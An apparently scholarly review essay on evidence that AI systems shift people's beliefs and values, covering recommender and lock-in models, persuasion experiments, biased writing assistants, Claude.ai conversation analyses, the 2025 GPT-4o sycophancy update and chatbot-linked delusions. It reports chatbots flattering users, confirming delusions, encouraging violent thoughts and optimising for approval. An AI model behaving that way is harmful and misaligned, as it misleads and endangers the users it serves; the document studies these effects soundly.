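The method was tested on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point for each click, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Users' preferences drifted furthest from where they began when the system ran without the method. Three versions of the method slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

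This result comes the closest of these formal results to Dai's worry about accidental corruption. The system changed its users' preferences by giving them what they liked, even though it gained nothing from the change. But the simulation can't show that real users' preferences change this way, because it was built on the assumption that people come to like what they see.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need to know how someone's preferences would have developed if the AI had acted differently. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't reveal the effects the method relies on without further assumptions. Designers must also decide which parts of a person's life to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with natural shifts reward, so Derek's case is a problem for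 it too, because an AI that ignores the change in Derek's preferences has no reason not to make him a poet.

### Feedback between people and an AI that learns from them

The models so far involve one AI and assume that the way people respond to it is fixed. But chatbot developers train new versions on what people write and how they rate answers, so a chatbot's influence on its users can shape the data used to train later versions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this feedback loop entrenches existing beliefs and can leave a whole population stuck with false ones.

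In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it, with some random error, and reports their current belief to an AI. The AI combines the reports and tells everyone the result. People then treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own reports. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report their increased confidence to the AI, which includes it in its next answer.

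The outcome depends on how many people are in the group and how much they and the AI trust each other. The group has N members, one of which is the AI, so there are N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Early random errors come to outweigh everything people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the group has zero probability of ever settling on the truth. If the factor is 1 or less, the group reaches the truth with probability one.

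This may not take much trust. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the multiplier is exactly 1. With both at 0.2, it is 4, so three trips around the loop multiply the recycled confidence by 64. For a chatbot with millions of users, almost any fixed level of trust would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows. If the AI gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), which averages their confidence instead of adding it up, the multiplier is just λ₂. False beliefs then lock in only if people trust the AI's stated belief more than their own. The theorem therefore leaves open whether real chatbots are near the threshold.

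Everyone in this model is sincere, including the AI, which has no agenda and honestly reports what it has learned. But the theorem is about beliefs with a correct answer, so applying it to values takes another step. A moral realist could treat the unknown number as the moral truth and people's intuitions as imperfect measurements of it. If there is no moral truth, the group can't be wrong in this sense, and the concern would have to be that people lose the variety of outlooks they once had. The model also leaves out things that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems gain from sources other than people.

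Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline would benefit future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics ended up close together near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

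These results are weak evidence about people. The simulated people were language models instructed to consult the authority, trust it to a specified degree, and update their views. They never received new evidence from outside. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement on an extreme view under those conditions, but a stubborn or well-informed public might respond differently.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between some 167,000 users and older ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the conversations, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The site switched to a newer version of a model three times in the usable data, and the trend in variety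 turned downward each time.

A sudden change at a switch is more informative than a slow trend, because most other causes would act gradually. But a new version may also attract different users or tasks. To check this, Qiu and colleagues compared each user's conversations before and after the switches, among the most active 1% of users. All six measures suggested less variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and their main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even a firm result would show only that people discuss a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot, which could happen without any change in what they value.

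### Work since 2025

Later papers address the problem but don't settle on an objective that avoids it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI's success at satisfying expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people's agency or has shaped what they want. The woman, for example, is content with the AI by December whether it supplied books or the feed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population instead of one user, and examines how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with changing circumstances, differences between people and the structure of their social ties.

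Other work tests the assumption that an AI can tell when someone's preferences have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's moral decisions over time and found that the decisions changed for different reasons. Some participants began to decide more simply, for instance by considering fewer factors. What they considered important may really have changed, or they may just have been getting tired of the questions. An AI that updated its picture of their values in both cases would sometimes attribute to them a preference they never had.

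## Experiments on how AI changes people's views

Formal models require assumptions about how people respond to an AI. Experiments can measure the response by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group a different AI and comparing what they say or do afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably an effect of the AI. Most of these experiments measure opinions about policy, and a few measure moral judgments. In many of the experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade.

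### Contests between AI and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI and human attempts to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

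The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
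| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly spent practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

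Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased them by 21.3 pence.

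These results are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts by text, at least when the two sides are strangers. They are weaker evidence about settings where people know and trust their adviser. They also don't show how often an AI would change people's minds without trying to, so their relevance to Dai's claim depends largely on what made the AI persuasive.

### What makes a model persuasive

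*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and larger project that compared AI persuaders with each other rather than with people. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, while control groups had no persuasive conversation. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

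The models' instructions mattered more. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing and a form of sympathetic listening called deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the project, models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims.

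Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's further training of the model. If OpenAI wasn't trying to make the model more persuasive, an ordinary update changed how strongly it influenced people.

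Among open-source models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling a model to make things up led it to make slightly more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a source of the AI's influence.

Another of their methods resembles the search that caused trouble for the retired teacher. The researchers trained a system to predict how much each possible reply would persuade a participant. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points of persuasion. The loss of accuracy was small, but this is poor evidence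 about much larger searches like the one in the teacher's case.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that people are bad at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so these findings are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups.

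The role of information supports Dai's concern in one way and weakens it in another. A sincere adviser also supplies a lot of relevant information quickly, so an AI could have much of this influence without trying to. The AI that gave the doctor a ten-step argument did something similar. But information mainly changes beliefs about facts. Someone who supports a policy because they learn it would save lives may still care about the same things as before.

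### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their contests, and 2,782 rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

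Most of the effect therefore seems to fade early, while a small part persists. If people kept losing 60% of the remaining effect each month, only 1% would be left after five months and 0.01% after ten. The participants in the contests had kept about 14%. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and participants.

A shift of 1.9 points is small, but people may talk to an AI thousands of times. Ten conversations about one issue would move someone 19 points if their lasting effects added up, but only 1.9 points if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. Extrapolating from a single chat to a lifetime with AI requires knowing the effect of repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a matter for future research.

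### Moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied something closer to values. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

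Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had given ratings low enough for it to raise, and theirs rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the acts in the control conversations barely changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the change after the first day was not statistically significant.

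The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and a rating that is extreme partly by chance tends to be less extreme the next time anyway. The control ratings could have moved inwards in this way without changing their average, which was close to the middle, because high ratings would have fallen as low ones rose. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses exclude this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a simpler way to do so.

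The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts. Teng and colleagues point out that its instructions concerned only immorality, not punishment. Still, if participants had come to care much less about fairness at work, one might expect them to want a lighter punishment for the manager, so their changed ratings of a few acts are weak evidence that their values changed.

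*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it gave a reason. The paper attributes this influence to the dilemma itself rather than to the chatbot's ability to argue. In the policy experiments, by contrast, the amount of information mattered a great deal. The result is also a problem for the idea that explicit reasoning will catch an AI's mistakes, because people who simply accept a verdict have no reasoning to check, unlike the doctor with her AI's ten-step argument.

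How far people defer to AI is less clear. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance, but the title suggests that this deference has limits.

### Influence that nobody asked for

People who ask a chatbot about a moral dilemma expect its answer to affect what they think, but they may not expect this of a writing assistant that suggests the next words as they type. Researchers have tested what happens when those suggestions favor one side of an issue.

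In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good, while the views of those who wrote without an opinionated assistant were evenly balanced. An assistant critical of social media shifted opinion the other way by about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to being more critical than about 58% of it.

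*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more serious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants moved towards the assistant's position in both their writing and a survey afterwards, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

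Participants' attitudes shifted even when the researchers told them about the bias, some before they wrote and others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This counts against the hope that people can protect themselves once they know an AI may be influencing them. It counts less against Shah's suggestion that an AI should warn its user about a particular one-sided letter and supply the missing counterarguments, because a general notice about bias gives people nothing to weigh against the text.

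In these experiments, the researchers introduced the bias on purpose. But participants saw only the suggestions, so a bias that developers introduced by accident would presumably affect them in the same way. Writing assistants are therefore closer to Dai's concern than the debating contests are, since users get the writing help they wanted and their views change as a side effect.

Prior knowledge seems to offer some protection against AI persuasion. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order, a system many people know little about. Biased information from an AI had a strong effect on attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the system were harder to persuade. In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was larger among participants who knew less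 about the issue. Both findings fit Dai's worry that people judge worst in unfamiliar situations, although these experiments involved unfamiliar voting rules and public policy, not new kinds of mind.

An AI can also pass on a bias without making an argument. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces, asked whether the faces looked more happy or more sad overall, and then showed them a biased AI's answer. Participants changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed, and working with the AI increased their bias. This tests the AI's influence on its users, which is one link in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modeled. Because the judgments were about faces, the result shows that people can absorb an AI's errors, but it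 does not show that they absorb its values.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of good advice, is a likely way for an AI to do harm while trying to please. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in the United States.

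In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, this chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

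People who discussed a real conflict with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who discussed one with the disapproving chatbot, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 for repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

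People nevertheless rated the approving replies as better, trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. When they were told that a reply came from an AI and not from a person, they thought less of it but were influenced just as much.

The experiments had no neutral group, so it is uncertain how much of this effect came from flattery. The approving chatbot may have made people more stubborn, the disapproving one may have made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which made a fair comparison hard to set up. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers also asked their questions right after the conversation, so it is unknown whether these people later apologized.

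Users' preference for approval may matter more to Dai's claim than the change in their judgment. An AI that judged its success by these users' feedback would learn to approve of them, as GPT-4o apparently did. The approving chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

### A month with a chatbot

Few experiments last longer than a single conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The researchers tracked loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and expected the effects to vary with a person's personality, social life and reasons for using it.

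The trial is closer to ordinary life than a 14-minute debate with a stranger. But for the widower who stopped calling his friends, its outcome measures could show only whether he had become lonelier or dependent on his AI companion. They could not show whether he still minded losing his friends, and so whether his values had changed. If he had stopped minding, he might even report being less lonely than before.

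### Influence in good directions

The same abilities can improve people's beliefs. In a 2024 study that followed participants for two months, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that personalized conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Both results count against the claim that talking to an AI generally makes people's thinking worse.

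Some of the persuasion experiments can also be read as showing moral improvement. Many people would call it an improvement if a conversation led someone to give more to Save the Children. People were more willing to apologize after talking to a chatbot that disapproved of their behavior than after talking to one that approved, and a candid friend might have the same effect. Teng and colleagues' chatbot made some people judge misconduct more strictly.

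However, the influence often works in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Costello, finding that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories too. Teng and colleagues' chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient, and writing assistants moved opinion towards whichever side their suggestions favored. Carlsmith discusses a test for persuasion, which is whether it would have worked whatever its content. These experiments come close to applying that test, and AI persuasion does poorly on it.

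The evidence isn't conclusive, because an AI that can argue both sides successfully may not argue them equally well. True claims might still have an advantage that becomes clear over many conversations, as critics correct the false ones. If so, sincere and accurate AI systems could improve people's views over time, even though any single conversation can mislead. Changes in opinion also don't show whether people became better at moral reasoning or more open to views they disliked. Someone who rejects a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot may have learned to weigh evidence or may have come to trust the chatbot.

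### The distance from Dai's claim

Dai's claim is about changes in what people ultimately care about that last for generations. The longest follow-up in these experiments was about ten months, and it concerned UK policies. In most of the experiments, the AI was instructed to push people in a chosen direction, which would not be true of a well-motivated AI in Dai's scenario. Those experiments show roughly how far one conversation with a persuasive AI can move people. A sincere AI might move them much less, or it might move them further over time because they would have good reason to trust it and would use it every day.

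There is some evidence that chatbots can shape people's political attitudes without being told to persuade them, from a paper by Yousefi and Madsen that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. This is closer to Dai's scenario than experiments in which AI is told to persuade, but it still concerns political attitudes rather than basic values.

A closer test would randomly assign people to use different assistants for several years. Several teams would each build an assistant that simply tries to help its users, including with questions about how to live, and all would try equally hard to make theirs honest. Another group of users would get an assistant that handled only practical tasks. A group without any AI would match Dai's baseline better, but few people might agree to go without AI for that long.

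Before starting, participants would describe what they cared about and say which possible changes in themselves they would welcome or dread. The forester, for example, would probably have dreaded becoming indifferent to future generations. Researchers would later compare these judgments with the changes that occurred. Because people can be wrong about their own values, the researchers would also record what participants did, such as how often they saw their friends and what they gave away.

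Using several sincere assistants would help separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of what an AI happened to mention. If people like the forester mostly kept their concern for the future with one assistant and mostly lost it with another, the difference would come from the assistants, even though both had tried to help. At the end, participants could spend six months without an assistant, hear the best case against their new views and discuss it with other people. Changes they reversed would be more likely to be corruption than changes they kept, though keeping a change wouldn't prove it was good.

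The experiment would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 1.9 points, the size that remained after ten months. This assumes that answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and that the researchers use the usual 5% significance level. If half the participants came to care more about future generations and the other half came to care less, the average might not move at all despite the damage, so the researchers would also have to follow each person's changes separately.

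Such a trial would still cover only part of one generation and test only the AI available at the time. It also could not easily measure how values spread between people, unless researchers gave everyone in a town the same assistant and compared towns.

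## What is observed in deployed systems

Records of real conversations come closer to the accidental harm Dai described than most of the persuasion experiments do, because ordinary users don't tell the AI how to influence them. But these records have no control group, so they rarely show what a person would have believed or wanted without the AI.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave people "disempowered", which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgment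 by leading them to put economic needs first when they know the facts and their own values differ. It could distort their action by misstating their position in a public comment they ask it to draft.

Transcripts seldom show what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For beliefs, they rated the potential as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For value judgments, the rating depended on how far the user handed moral questions over to the AI, and for actions, on how far the user handed over decisions that involved their values.

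The researchers drew a random sample of conversations from December 12–19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations.

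The table converts the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study into approximate counts per million conversations.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 17,000 | 4,100 | 760 |
| Distorted value judgments | 14,000 | 4,800 | 480 |
| Distorted actions | 21,000 | 8,800 | 170 |

The figure of 760 comes from the paper's more exact rate of 0.076%. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, 76,000 of them would be of this kind. They examined each conversation separately, so they can't say how many people this involves, and one heavy user could account for many of the conversations.

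The severe counts are also sensitive to small classification errors. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's rating matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Moderate cases of distorted beliefs are more than five times as common as severe ones, so if the model rated one moderate case in ten as severe, over half of the 760 severe ratings would be wrong.

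The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found about 480 cases per million for beliefs and 180 for actions. In one group of cases, users sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found no cases for value judgments, the category closest to Dai's concern.

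This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. The researchers had no confirmed example to test their classifier for value judgments on, and it could detect a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation. The definition also leaves out the kind of change Dai feared, because it compares a person's judgments with the values that person holds at the time. By spring, the forester who cleared her oaks was judging and acting in line with her new values, so under this definition nothing was wrong with her decision.

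Still, the study bears on Dai's claim because Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, "however well-intentioned" it is. They connect the extreme case to existential risk, since people whose judgments and actions had all stopped being their own might be little more than a medium through which AI lives. The data don't show how likely this extreme case is.

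All the conversations were with Claude, and two of the study's four authors were at Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that when AI companies publish analyses, they often choose the questions themselves. It has piloted a program in which three outside institutions ran their own studies on data about how people use Claude.

### What users asked for and how they rated it

Users mostly invited the influence by asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they usually accepted the answer. When the AI distorted beliefs, it mostly flattered and agreed with people, and only rarely invented facts. In some severe cases, it confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. These conversations tended to escalate, with each confirmation supporting a more elaborate belief. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts were usually more stable, as the user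 kept asking about the same partner or quarrel.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk was also higher when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it, or treating it as an authority.

Asking an AI for a moral judgment doesn't necessarily harm the person who asks. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients reasonably defer to doctors and that deference isn't harmful in itself. A woman who asks an AI whether her husband's behavior is abusive may get a blunt, correct and useful answer. Under the study's criteria, a habit of asking such questions would still count as potential distortion, because the AI would be deciding what is right and wrong.

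On Claude.ai, where users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a distorted action or value judgment had actually occurred, since those signs often included regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore miss false beliefs that users were glad to have adopted, such as conspiracy theories.

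To see whether training would reinforce this behavior, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies to guide an assistant's training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best from increasingly large sets. The same kind of search went wrong for the retired teacher, but here selecting from larger sets barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Although it didn't remove the problem, the preference model did better than raw user ratings would suggest, possibly because its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

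To study the trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps other conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of the increase.

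The increase may still be due more to changes in who gives ratings than to changes in AI. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with this potential rises from 5% to 6.25% with no change in how people use the AI. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The rise came soon after the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

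### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an updated version of GPT-4o came to flatter users and why the company's checks missed the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

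OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal.

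Several checks then failed to stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

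The user trial was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, their ratings will both train a model to flatter and make the flattering model look like a success. The testers' unease was more useful because they were judging something other than whether they felt pleased.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that even desirable qualities, such as trying to be useful or supportive, can have unintended side effects. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests.

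### Whether a system trained to please is well-motivated

OpenAI meant well, but Dai's claim is about the AI's motives. Rewarding replies that users like could produce a system that tries to help people but mistakes their approval for evidence that it is helping. It could also produce a system that seeks approval whether or not this helps anyone. Only the first is well-motivated by Christiano's definition.

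A sincere helper and an approval seeker would behave alike in most conversations. They would differ when approval and the user's interests clearly conflict. Suppose a man says he feels wonderful and has stopped taking his medication. A sincere helper that knew this was dangerous would warn him, even if he would probably give it a thumbs-down. If a system congratulated him but properly warned a nurse who asked about the same drug, it would look more like an approval seeker. This evidence wouldn't be decisive, because the system might just have learned different habits for different kinds of conversation.

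If systems trained to please mostly seek approval, much of the harm they do is evidence of the risk from badly motivated AI, and research on motivation could prevent it. If they are mostly sincere but mistaken, the same harm supports Dai's concern about well-motivated AI. The GPT-4o episode doesn't show which is true, and counting it as evidence for both risks would make each look better supported than it is.

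### Delusions linked to chatbots

The most alarming reports concern people who became delusional while using chatbots heavily. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and became convinced over three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. They also describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged her and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants.

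"AI psychosis" is a provisional label for such cases, not a formal diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that these cases develop through a loop. Someone starts using a chatbot for ordinary tasks, learns to trust it, and gradually brings up more personal matters. When they mention a strange idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, sometimes with invented facts. The person becomes more convinced and spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might object. Lack of sleep can make this worse.

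*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

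These logs fit the proposed loop, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because many of the participants came from a support group and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Without logs from similar people who stayed well, it is also unclear how well sycophancy distinguishes the harmful conversations from ordinary ones.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

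Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Futurism reports that the search found 181 notes mentioning chatbots. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the notes documented harm in 38 patients. Dividing 38 by 54,000 wouldn't give a reliable rate of harm, because a note mentions chatbots only if a patient or clinician brought them up and someone wrote it down.

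OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI considers a concern when it comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The two groups partly overlap. ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

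Both numbers could be far off. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag 99 of the 100 sick people in a population of a million, but also about 10,000 healthy ones.

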